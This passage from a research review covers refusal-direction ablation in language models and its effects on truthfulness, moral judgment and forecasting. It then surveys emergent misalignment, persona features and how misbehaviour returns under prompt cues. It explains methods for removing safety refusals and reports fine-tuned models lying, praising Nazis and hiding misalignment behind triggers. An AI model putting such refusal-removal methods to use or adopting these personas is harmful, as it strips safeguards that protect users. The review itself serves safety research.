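*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) examines whether models that refuse to discuss events that are politically sensitive in China still know the facts about them. Deleting the direction behind these refusals eliminated them, whereas deleting control directions reduced them by at most 8.3 percentage points. Human coders checked 32 of the resulting answers and found that about 53 percent were accurate, 22 percent were partly factual, and none described the wrong event. The models had therefore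 kept much of the relevant knowledge. But removing a refusal does not guarantee an honest answer, since a quarter of the answers still contained fabrications or evaded the question.

Removing refusal hardly changes a model's general knowledge and ability. Arditi and colleagues compared the largest model in each of their five families with its edited version on exam questions, science questions and school mathematics. No score fell by more than 1.4 points or rose by more than 1.5. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B eleven tests of reasoning, coding, mathematics and instruction following. Ablation changed no score by more than 1.8 points.

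### Moral judgment

Reblitz-Richardson also asked the three models for a verdict on 48 moral scenarios, with a forced choice between answers. On so few scenarios, small changes in accuracy amount to one or two verdicts:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 36, then 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.875 | 0.812 | 42, then 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.604 | 36, then 29 |

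Reblitz-Richardson gives a second pair of accuracies for Olmo 3, "0.73 against 0.75", from a separate run. In that run, ablation reduced refusal on a mixture of borderline and harmful requests from 25 percent to zero. The paper does not specify which accuracy was measured before ablation. The rise from 0.75 to 0.79 comes from the comparison of all three models, which measured refusal only on harmful requests. In both runs, the change in judgment is too small to mean much.

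In a third test of Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson deleted the refusal direction from the activations at a single layer instead of editing the weights. Accuracy on 120 moral questions was 0.742 before and 0.750 after. The deletion changed the model's decision on 50 of 100 harmful requests, but it did not remove refusal, since 33 of the changes were from compliance to refusal and 17 were the other way. Deleting five random directions changed no decisions. In Olmo 3, then, an intervention can change many refusal decisions without measurably affecting moral judgment.

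In Llama, by contrast, deleting the refusal direction lowered accuracy by seven scenarios, although the model still refused almost half of the harmful requests. The loss is specific to the refusal direction. Deleting random directions matched in magnitude left accuracy at 0.747 on average, with a spread of 0.007, and at twice that magnitude it stayed at 0.74. Deleting a "persona" direction, which separates text in an assistant's voice from neutral text, left it at 0.75.

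Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the ablation at half strength, which subtracts only half of each activation's component along the direction:

h′ = h − ½(r·h)r

Llama's accuracy had already fallen by 0.083, or four scenarios, with a 95 percent interval of 0.02 to 0.17. It still refused 90 percent of the harmful requests, the same as before, so a loss of refusal did not cause the decline in judgment. Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that Llama's refusals depend on broad moral content, and deleting a direction that carries this content removes some of it.

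Judgment might also have declined first because the model refuses whenever the refusal signal passes a threshold. If the signal on most harmful requests is more than twice as strong as it needs to be, the model will still refuse them when the signal is halved, whereas even a small change can reverse a close moral verdict. We therefore can't infer from the order in which the two declined whether the direction is mainly involved in judgment or refusal.

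Overall accuracy also doesn't separate approvals of wrong acts from condemnations of right ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction pushed models toward negative words whatever the question was, so deleting it might only make Llama more likely to approve of things. In that case, most of the new errors should be approvals of wrong acts, and Llama should condemn right acts no more often than before. If Llama had lost moral information, both kinds of error should increase. Seven scenarios are too few to decide between these explanations.

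Kabir and Tiganj tested the same Qwen and Llama models on ETHICS, a much larger collection of moral questions, and found no special weakness in Llama. On everyday moral judgments, ablation lowered Qwen's accuracy from 72.3 to 68.1 percent and Llama's from 70.8 to 66.9. On questions about which of two outcomes is better, Qwen lost 2.4 points and Llama 3.0. Scores on recognizing character traits changed by less than a point. The remaining two parts, on duties and justice, are uninformative because both models scored about 50 percent on them even before ablation.

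In two other tests, Kabir and Tiganj found the reverse of Reblitz-Richardson's pattern. In one, the models rated harmful requests instead of answering them, scoring how far each request violated safety policy, how firmly a safe assistant should refuse it and how much usable harmful guidance it sought. After ablation, Llama's ratings changed little, while Qwen's became noticeably more lenient. In the other, ToxiGen, which tests whether models recognize hateful statements about minorities, Qwen's score fell from 83.4 to 68.4 percent, but Llama's only from 84.9 to 83.0.

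Kabir and Tiganj's edit also seems to have removed Llama's refusals more completely than Reblitz-Richardson's did. It raised compliance with harmful requests from 23 to 78 percent, yet the model's moral judgment declined less. This weakens the idea that refusal and moral judgment are inseparable in Llama. The damage to moral judgment probably depends a good deal on which direction researchers choose and how they edit the weights, although the two studies also used different questions.

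### Removing refusal by training instead

Kabir and Tiganj compared ablation with training models to imitate harmful answers and with reinforcement learning that rewarded models for writing their own. All three methods produced models that complied with nearly every harmful request, but the methods affected the models' judgment differently.

The models trained by reinforcement learning still rated harmful requests as serious violations that a safe assistant should refuse, but then fulfilled them. This is the clearest case of a model doing what it rates as wrong. The models trained by imitation mostly lost the ability to make such ratings, but they lost much of their other ability too. Llama's score on school mathematics, for example, fell from 76.9 to 2.4 percent. Its poor moral judgment may be just one part of a general breakdown, so it is weak evidence that its values changed.

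Kabir and Tiganj next told the models to reflect on safety standards before answering. On a scale where 5 is the most harmful, the reinforcement-trained Qwen's score fell from 5.0 to 1.0, but the imitation-trained Qwen's fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. They conclude that a reminder works when the model has kept its judgment. The Llama results do not support this, because the imitation-trained Llama, whose judgment had collapsed, improved about as much (4.9 to 2.5) as the reinforcement-trained one (5.0 to 2.7). The reminder also made the ablated models less harmful, Llama more than Qwen, so ablation had not made them comply with harmful requests regardless of their instructions.

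In another test, Kabir and Tiganj restored the original refusal direction in the altered models' activations. Refusal largely returned in the ablated models, partly in the reinforcement-trained ones and not at all in the imitation-trained ones. This suggests that ablation leaves most of the mechanism around refusal intact. Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training with different random seeds or match the two training methods in length or intensity, so the ranking of the methods is provisional.

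### A small, recurrent loss of truthfulness

Truthfulness is the one area where ablation has a cost in study after study. Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fall a little when refusal goes:

| Study | Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Gemma 7B | 47.1 | 44.7 | −2.4 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Yi 34B | 55.4 | 51.9 | −3.5 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 52.8 | 51.8 | −1.0 |
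| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | 61.8 | 59.5 | −2.3 |
| Arditi and colleagues | Qwen 72B | 56.4 | 55.0 | −1.4 |
| Kabir and Tiganj | Qwen2.5-7B | 62.9 | 60.2 | −2.7 |
| Kabir and Tiganj | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0 | 50.8 | −4.2 |

In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), the drop was 7.1 points, while scores on three tests of general ability changed by at most one point. *Efficient Refusal Ablation in LLM through Optimal Transport* (2026) removes refusal with a more elaborate method and describes the resulting TruthfulQA scores as comparable to the original models', which could still mean a loss of a point or two.

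The standard multiple-choice score is the probability that the model gives to the true answers on the list, as a share of the probability it gives to all of them:

score = P(true answers) / [P(true answers) + P(false answers)]

If this share falls from 0.62 to 0.59 on a question, the model still gives more probability to true answers than to false ones, but its score drops three points. An average loss of two or three points could therefore come from small shifts on many questions or complete reversals on a few.

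The models probably haven't forgotten the facts, because a general loss of knowledge should also lower their scores on exam questions. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA includes categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. An edited model might have the same beliefs but be more likely to repeat a conspiracy theory. Arditi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training away a model's safeguards lowered its TruthfulQA score, so the effect is not limited to ablation.

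The wording of the answers may also affect TruthfulQA scores. The true answer is often a denial, for example that nothing in particular happens to people who crack their knuckles. If the refusal direction makes negative words more likely in general, ablating it makes denials less likely whether or not they are true. Researchers could check this with questions whose true answer is affirmative and whose popular but false answer is a denial. If the explanation is right, ablation should raise the score on those questions.

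The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimized reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, so part of the loss may be harder to separate from refusal.

Kabir and Tiganj measured a related kind of honesty by asking models about things that do not exist, where a truthful model should say it doesn't know of them. Ablation raised the rate at which Qwen accepted the false premise from 60.8 to 75.5 percent, but lowered Llama's from 16.0 to 12.5 percent. An increase like Qwen's would be natural, because admitting ignorance is a way of declining to answer, and Joad and colleagues found that different kinds of refusal have a common core.

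The models that had learned to comply through reinforcement learning accepted nearly every invented entity, 98.8 percent for Qwen and 97.0 percent for Llama. They also claimed to have done things they could not do. Kabir and Tiganj then briefly trained the models to admit when they could not do something. False acceptances fell to 2.0 percent for Llama but only to 78.8 percent for Qwen, and both models still complied with harmful requests at nearly the same rate as before.

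### Disposition where there is nothing to refuse

There is less evidence about the models' broader behavior. Arditi and colleagues suggest, based on preliminary experiments, that ablation does not change a model's personality in conversation. Kabir and Tiganj gave their models questionnaires designed for people, covering general personality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. Ablation changed the responses moderately, and differently in the two model families. Imitation of harmful answers changed the responses most. But a questionnaire measures how a model describes itself, which may not match how it acts.

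Reblitz-Richardson measured compliance with borderline requests under instructions that gave each model different personas. After refusal was ablated, compliance rose from 75 to 100 percent in Olmo 3, from 90 to 100 percent in Qwen and from 70 to 95 percent in Llama. In Olmo 3, the differences between personas almost disappeared. Moral understanding had not restrained that model much even before ablation, when it complied 77 percent of the time if it recognized the moral content of a request and 73 percent if it did not.

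The tests above all examine how models answer sensitive requests or describe themselves. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Aleksander Fafuła looked for changes in an unrelated task, weekly stock predictions. He compared two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, with abliterated versions of each, both made by one publisher. Each of the four versions assessed 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange five times in each of 18 weeks, for 5,400 predictions per version and 21,600 in all. None of the versions refused to make any of the predictions.

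Along with each prediction, the models had to state their confidence from 0 to 1, choose a time horizon and write a "confession", a sentence of criticism of their own decision. The table gives the change after refusal removal, with 95 percent intervals in parentheses:

| Measure | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
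| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Share of one-week horizons | −0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.0) | −42.0 points (−46.5 to −37.5) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Words such as "although" per 100 words of confession | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

The optimism result is the most reliable because Fafuła registered that prediction in advance. Prices mostly rose during the 18 weeks, but this cannot explain why the abliterated versions were more optimistic than the originals, which were given the same material. The abliterated versions were also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. No version predicted the market with any skill, so the extra optimism did not reflect better forecasting.

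The results on doubt are less certain. Fafuła also predicted that abliteration would remove the least confident predictions, but almost no version made any predictions below his confidence threshold. He drew up the list of uncertainty words only after collecting the data. Stated confidence scores are also a poor measure of how stable a model's decisions are. Abliterated Gemma's scores were slightly lower than the original's, but its judgments were just as consistent when it was given the same case repeatedly.

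Fafuła's checks show how easily such a comparison can go wrong. The abliterated Gemma came with an outdated template that garbled its instructions, so he discarded its results and collected new ones. An earlier pilot, which compared two models whose publishers had compressed the weights differently, suggested that abliteration eliminates low-confidence predictions, but the clean experiment contradicted this for Gemma.

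### Changed values, collateral damage or freer speech

These side effects have three plausible explanations. Removing refusal may have changed the model's preferences. It may have damaged other computations that also used the deleted direction. Or the model's assessments may be unchanged, and its outputs may only express them with less restraint.

Fafuła argues that the changes are collateral damage from abliteration. He reasons that the original models never refused to make a prediction, so abliteration had no suppressed opinion to release. And if abliteration had simply made the models answer more freely, both should have become more confident, but Gemma became less confident.

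Activations have some component along the refusal direction on every input, so the direction may influence the model even when it doesn't refuse, contrary to what the first argument assumes. Suppose harmless requests average 2.8 along the direction in some model and harmful ones 7.8. Ablation sets the component to 0 for both, which takes even harmless requests outside their usual range. If the component also contributes to caution, removing it could make a model less guarded in a conversation with nothing to refuse. The second argument rests on a drop of less than one point out of 100 in Gemma's average confidence. Most of the contrast between the families comes from Qwen's large rise.

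There is good evidence that removing refusal also makes models speak more freely in other settings. In the study of criminal courts, 12.3 percent of the original model's summaries of legal texts were judged to be sanitized, compared with 3.7 percent after abliteration. The original sometimes left out crucial details of an offense that the edited model kept. Removing refusal had mixed effects on honesty, however. The edited model was more faithful to its source and franker about unpleasant facts, but its TruthfulQA score fell because it was somewhat more likely to endorse common misconceptions.

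Optimism could be another effect of a general bias against negative words. Predicting a fall, denying a popular myth and condemning an act all require a negative answer. A single shift toward positive wording could therefore explain the stock predictions and the lower TruthfulQA scores, and perhaps Llama's moral errors. Fafuła mentions general positivity as a possible explanation. A simple test would be to ask the models whether a share should be sold, so that "yes" is the pessimistic answer. If abliteration made "yes" more common, the change would be in the models' wording rather than in their underlying forecasts.

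The evidence for changed values is stronger when refusal is removed by training than by ablation. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o scored 7 percent on a test for misaligned answers before any further fine-tuning, and attributes this to the helpful-only training. Ablation has produced scattered side effects, most of them small. None of the studies above tested whether an ablated model weighs honesty against kindness differently, for example, or treats a person in distress with less care.

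### Controls that would tell them apart

The most obvious control is to ablate a random direction, but the control must remove as much of the activation as the real ablation does. A typical activation is almost perpendicular to a random direction, so simply deleting that direction would do little to any model, and an unchanged result would not be evidence about the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson matched the magnitude and added the persona direction as a meaningful alternative, so Llama's loss of judgment in that experiment is hard to attribute to general disruption. Fafuła had no random control, so a different edit of similar size might also have made his models more optimistic.

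Random damage can also have large effects. *SafeEvo* (2026) tested this with model components instead of directions. In Qwen 2.5 7B, switching off a set of components identified with safety reduced the refusal rate from 61.0 to 0.6 percent, while switching off a random set of the same size reduced it to 22.6 percent. In a Mistral model, the random set raised the refusal rate from 35.9 to 42.1 percent. The study used only one random set for each model, and several would be needed to know how typical these effects are.

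Comparing several independent edits of the same model would help identify collateral damage. A change that varies with the choice of direction, or shrinks when the direction is more precise, probably comes from the edit, while one that appears after every successful removal is more likely to be part of losing refusal. The conflicting results for Qwen and Llama, and the smaller TruthfulQA losses with optimized directions, suggest that much of the damage depends on the edit. Fafuła's two models came from one publisher whose exact procedure is not public, so we can't tell whether the change in optimism also depends on the edit.

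To test whether removing refusal only makes a model speak more freely, researchers could instruct the original model to answer bluntly. If its answers then matched those of the abliterated version, the edit would have changed only how the model expresses itself. A change of values should affect the model's choices as well as its phrasing, and should persist when researchers reword the question or swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".

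The control most often missing is the pretrained base model. In Kabir and Tiganj and in Fafuła, the "base" model is the chat model before the edit, so their experiments cannot show whether alignment training introduced the traits they measured, such as caution about stocks or honesty about invented entities.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares ten models that differ in their training with versions whose refusal was removed by the same kind of ablation. Seven of the models come from a project that introduced safety during pretraining. Models whose safety training consisted only of refusals were the most fragile. Those that had also learned from filtered and rewritten text, with tags to mark unsafe material, kept part of their safe behavior after ablation.

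## Whether values and character also lie along removable directions

Most of these models kept their moral judgment when they lost refusal, but none of the edits targeted that judgment. If moral value, or a model's whole character, also lay along a few directions, someone could remove those directions too. Researchers have looked for them in models' ratings of good and bad, and in models that began behaving badly in many situations after a little training.

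### Moral value and other kinds of good

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high price. They wrote 17 sentences about acts ranging from very wrong to very good. For each sentence, they made some versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors and others that mention an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch on a nurse's wrist at a kidney donation. People rated the sentences' morality and grammar almost independently, with a correlation of only 0.05.

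Many open models did not keep grammar separate from morality. In Qwen2.5 7B, grammar ratings correlated with morality at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of a faultless sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77, and that of a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water 9.29. Its ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and at no more than 0.30 with actual prices. Closed models kept grammar separate, but several of them also confused economic value with morality. Moral ratings themselves hardly depended on grammar or price. The confusion was present in base models as well as in their trained versions, so alignment training did not create it.

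Cho and colleagues then extracted a direction for each kind of value by the difference of means. For moral value they used 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones. For grammar they contrasted correct with incorrect sentences, and for economic value expensive objects with cheap ones (a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg, for instance). Ordinary ablation of the moral direction did not reliably disrupt moral ratings, so they subtracted the component twice:

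h′ = h − 2(m·h)m

Here m is the moral direction, with length one. The operation turns a component of 4 along m into −4, and applying it again restores the original activation, so it deletes nothing. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this flip lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. If the ratings depended only on the component along m, the correlation should have turned negative, so the model must also have used moral information from somewhere else. The comparison with refusal is inexact, because the ablation that removes refusal acts on every layer, while Cho and colleagues flipped the direction at one layer at a time, so other layers could supply the information again.

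The flip also improved Qwen's economic and grammar ratings. The correlation between its economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and its grammar ratings moved closer to human ones. Ratings of animal size, a control, did not change. Moral information had apparently been interfering with judgments about grammar and price.

This kind of overlap makes it hard to remove one value from a model without disturbing others. If the economic direction e has a cosine c with m, the flip changes the economic component from e·h to e·h − 2c(m·h). With c = 0.3 and a moral component of 4, the economic component drops by 2.4, although the flip targets only m. By this arithmetic alone, the flip might just replace a bias toward good deeds with a bias against them, so the improvement probably also depends on how later layers process the result.

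Specific moral values overlap too. *Steering Geometry* (2026) examines 20 values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which describes some values as compatible and others as opposed. Pushing a model's activations toward one value strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones. Methods that derive the direction from the desired behavior steered the models about as well but showed little of this structure, so the overlap depends partly on how researchers find the directions.

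*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports somewhat more selective effects. In OLMo-2 7B, deleting the direction for one moral foundation (a broad concern such as care or loyalty) damaged the model's text about that foundation more than its text about the others. The test used 48 prompts and did not try deleting a random direction for comparison, so part of the damage may come from deleting any direction at all.

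### Emergent misalignment

These experiments concern what a model calls good. The evidence on character, the model's disposition to act well or badly, comes mostly from studies of emergent misalignment. Cho and colleagues suspect that the two are connected, and that training that reverses one value also reverses the values entangled with it, but they have not tested this.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 and later described it in *Nature*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant writes insecure code without being asked to and without warning the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20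 percent of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions.

In the most informative control, the training data contained the same insecure code, but the user asked for it for a course on computer security. Models trained on this version mostly did not develop the broad misalignment. So the misalignment depends less on the code than on what the code implies about whoever would write it. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version does become misaligned when a question contains cues from the training prompts.

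In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a team at OpenAI extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. A helpful-only version of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree. A model without refusal training therefore still has good conduct to lose, and refusal training did little to protect that conduct in these experiments. When the team used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, however, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the safety-trained one, so refusal training may offer some protection there.

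### Features that turn the behavior on and off

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million dictionary entries, or *features*. They measured how much each feature's average activation had risen after the bad training and took 1,000 of those that had risen most. They tested each one by *steering*, which adds a multiple of the feature's direction f to every activation at one layer:

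h′ = h + αf

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. The team kept α small enough that at most 10 percent of the answers became incoherent.

Ten features had the strongest effects. The team named the most powerful one the "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. This activation rose when only 5 percent of the training data was bad and the models still scored zero for misalignment.

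Several of the other features concern sarcasm, and they produce different misconduct from the toxic persona feature. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features produced factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misconduct seen in any fine-tuned model. Bad character in GPT-4o therefore seems to involve a few directions rather than one.

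OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features that became weaker. The feature that weakened most is active on clear explanatory prose, and especially on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models, and less than 1 percent of answers were incoherent.

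Many of the features that corrected misalignment in this way seldom made the original model malicious when OpenAI suppressed them. To make GPT-4o malicious, the researchers had to strengthen something else. Refusal is different, because deleting one direction is enough to change the behavior. However, the researchers suppressed the features one at a time, so suppressing several together might have a larger effect.

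The basic result also holds outside OpenAI's models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on harmful medical, legal or security advice. After this training, 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers were misaligned. They then steered versions trained only on good advice. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a feature active on requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant raised misalignment to 62 percent, more than training on harmful advice had.

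That figure is exceptional. Only about a fifth of the features that Vetter and colleagues selected by hand produced any misalignment. In the other three models, the selected features produced average misalignment of 2 to 5 percent, compared with 0.2 percent or less for random features from the same pool. The best results for removing misalignment were also strong. Weakening one feature in Gemma 2 brought misalignment in the misaligned versions close to 1 percent. But the features that caused the most misalignment were often not the ones that removed it, so a direction that can produce a behavior may not be the one that training used.

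### One shared direction or several

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2025 that the misaligned models all change in the same way. If so, removing a single direction might be enough to repair them. They extracted a misalignment direction from each of several versions of one model, which had been trained on different kinds of bad advice. According to Nadaf's summary, the directions had cosine similarities above 0.8 with one another in nearly every layer. Deleting one of these directions at every layer lowered misalignment from 17 percent to 0.25 percent in the model it came from. Deleting it from two differently trained versions reduced their misalignment by 90 and 78 percent.

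The shared direction depends on the training data having a similar form. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared versions of Olmo 3.1 32B. The average cosine was 0.77 between the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those from bad medical advice and insecure code. Format explains part of the gap. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code without changing its content, the cosine between the old and new directions in a Qwen model was only 0.46.

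An attempt to repair the medical model by deleting the insecure-code model's direction raised its misalignment from 4.48 to 15.28 percent, while deleting its own direction lowered it to 1.30 percent. The increase is odd because the two directions are almost perpendicular. It may mean that the insecure-code direction supported good behavior in the medical model, or that deleting a direction at that layer can do harm more generally. The comparison included no random direction, so it can't show which explanation is right.

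*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds a similarly mixed result for attention heads. At three locations that matter in several misaligned models, activations from one model could partly replace those from another, so independently trained models share only part of the mechanism.

All the directions above come from comparisons that involve a misaligned model, so they do not show whether the model had the same structure before the bad training. Nadaf looked for it in the original Qwen2.5 14B, which had already gone through alignment training. The model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected only the description. For each of four fields, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference.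 The sets from different fields overlapped about 650 times as much as random sets would.

Nadaf fixed these directions in advance and then deleted or added them:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| None, after training on bad advice | 27.7% | (not applicable) |
| Deletion throughout the training on bad advice | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Addition to the original model, at the highest dose in the planned range | 45.4% | no misalignment |

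Deleting the directions after the bad training had a smaller effect, removing 36 percent of the misalignment (95 percent interval, 17 to 52 percent). So the misalignment did not form without these directions, but once it had formed, much of it survived their deletion and may no longer have depended on them.

The model that scored zero in the table, which trained without these directions, also did not learn to give the narrow bad advice. The deletion may therefore have removed its capacity to represent a reckless speaker at all. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment cannot tell whether this happened and that it covers only one model.

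### Storing a character or selecting one

These results have two possible explanations. A few directions may encode the model's character, in which case its values are as compact as refusal and someone who finds those directions can delete the values. Or the directions may only select among characters whose content is spread through the network, in which case turning off a direction leaves that content intact.

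The selection reading is close to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. It can be written as

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(c|x) P(y|x, c)

where c runs over the characters the model can simulate. P(c|x) is the weight that the model gives to character c after the prompt x, and P(y|x, c) is the probability that this character would answer y. The first factor selects a character, and the second contains what the character is like.

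A calculation shows how training on a narrow task could then change a model's behavior broadly. Suppose the model's behavior is a mixture of two assistants, a careful one with a weight of 0.99 and a malicious one with a weight of 0.01. The malicious assistant would write insecure code half the time, and the careful one once in a thousand times. If the model updated these weights by Bayes's rule, a single example of insecure code would raise the malicious assistant's weight on every topic to (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 0.83. If the user had asked for insecure code for a course, both assistants would write it equally often and the weights would not change. Fine-tuning does not literally apply Bayes's rule, but the calculation matches the results of Betley and colleagues' experiment and its educational control.

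The steering results favor selection. The researchers add the same vector for every question, yet the model gives different bad answers to different questions. A vector of a few thousand numbers cannot contain all those answers, so their content must come from the rest of the network. Removing a direction supports the same conclusion about good conduct. Removal adds no information, so when a misaligned model then starts giving decent answers again, whatever produces them must have survived the bad training.

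Someone who thinks a model's values lie along a few directions could accept all of this. They would say that the rest of the network only stores knowledge of what a careful or a malicious person would say, and that the value itself is the preference for one over the other, which lies along those few directions. The two views differ more clearly on finer features of character, such as how the model weighs honesty against kindness. If a model loses its good conduct and restoring a single direction brings back the same trade-offs as before, those trade-offs were stored elsewhere in the network. The studies above mostly counted malicious answers, which is too coarse a measure to show whether this happens.

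The difference matters less for misuse than it might seem, because anyone who can change a model's activations or weights can still change which character it selects. But if the model is selecting between characters, the good one is probably recoverable.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) presents evidence against pure selection and argues that bad training also damages the characters. Costa and Vicente trained one version of each of four models, including GPT-4o, on insecure code and another on secure code. Every version answered a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 ordinary characters, such as tour guides. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the extremes of the scale rose from 19 percent to 73 percent after training on insecure code, and to 48 percent after training on secure code. Across the four models, a measure of how consistently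 they repeated an answer in the same role fell by an average of 75 percent after insecure code and 60 percent after secure code.

Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind, but insecure code adds to it. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so they had not simply broken down. Costa and Vicente also found that the misaligned models answered differently from the original models playing a toxic character. The original models rated care and fairness low in that role, while most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they played no role, even though they behaved worse in conversation than before.

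*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes another explanation that doesn't involve the model taking on a new character. Alignment training may strengthen a set of directions that support safe behavior in many fields, and training on bad examples in one narrow field may weaken or reverse them. This would explain why restoring a helpful-assistant feature works so well. The explanation fits less well with OpenAI's finding that suppressing such features seldom makes the original model malicious.

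Li and colleagues object for a different reason to the idea that bad training changes a model's character. Using the model's activations from before training, they measured how far each test question lay from the average of the bad training examples. The closer a question was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Models instructed to be evil showed no such pattern on average. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that activations from before the bad training could predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

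This counts against a complete switch to one evil character. It counts less against selection as the formula describes it, because P(c|x) depends on the prompt, so a model may favor the bad character only on prompts that resemble its training.

### How easily the behavior returns

How quickly a model recovers its good conduct is the most direct evidence on whether training erased a character or only switched the model to another one. Relearning an erased character should take a lot of training, but switching back should take only a few examples, which could come from an unrelated field.

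Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, but the OpenAI team found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. A similar number of correct answers about health, a subject unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent. The model's general good conduct had therefore survived the training on insecure code. However, the model retrained on health answers remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The original training on insecure code was also brief, so the result does not show that good character would survive longer training.

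The bad character also persists after training that appears to remove it. Dubiński and colleagues took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Models that then passed the standard tests still gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

Mixing the good and bad examples together had the same result. GPT-4o trained on a mixture that was 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard questions, but 25 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only when they contained fish. The model answered ordinary questions well, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. Both characters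 were evidently still in the network, and seemingly irrelevant details of the prompt determined which one the model expressed.

Renewed bad training has a similar effect. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a few steps of it can make a repaired model fully misaligned again, and that this happens faster the longer the first round of bad training lasted. Such experiments need careful controls. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) put models through cycles of bad, good and bad training. Nadaf reports that an apparent immunity they acquired along the way vanished once the answers in the different phases were the same length.

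Nadaf also tried to edit the persona directions out of the weights after training. Adding the directions back to the activations then produced misalignment at the same dose as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97 percent of the new set lay within the space that the edit was supposed to clear. All the edits translated directions into weights the same way, so a better method might succeed.

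These experiments remove a bad character from a model that also has a good one. An experiment on refusal and values would need to do the reverse. It would delete the directions that support good conduct from every layer of an aligned model, then compare how many examples the edited model and the base model each need to learn that conduct. If the edited model needed as many as the base model, the deletion would have destroyed something the conduct depended on. If it needed far fewer, and examples about one virtue also restored virtues they didn't mention, the deleted directions would only have selected a character that the rest of the network still contained.

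## Differences between the weights before and after alignment training

Steering and ablation show how a finished model produces its answers. When a developer publishes a model's weights from before and after a training stage, researchers can also subtract the earlier weights from the later ones. The difference, called the weight update, contains everything the stage changed, but as billions of unlabeled numbers. Researchers have counted how many of these numbers are nonzero, measured how many independent directions they span, and searched for a part of the weights that serves only safety.

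### How many weights change

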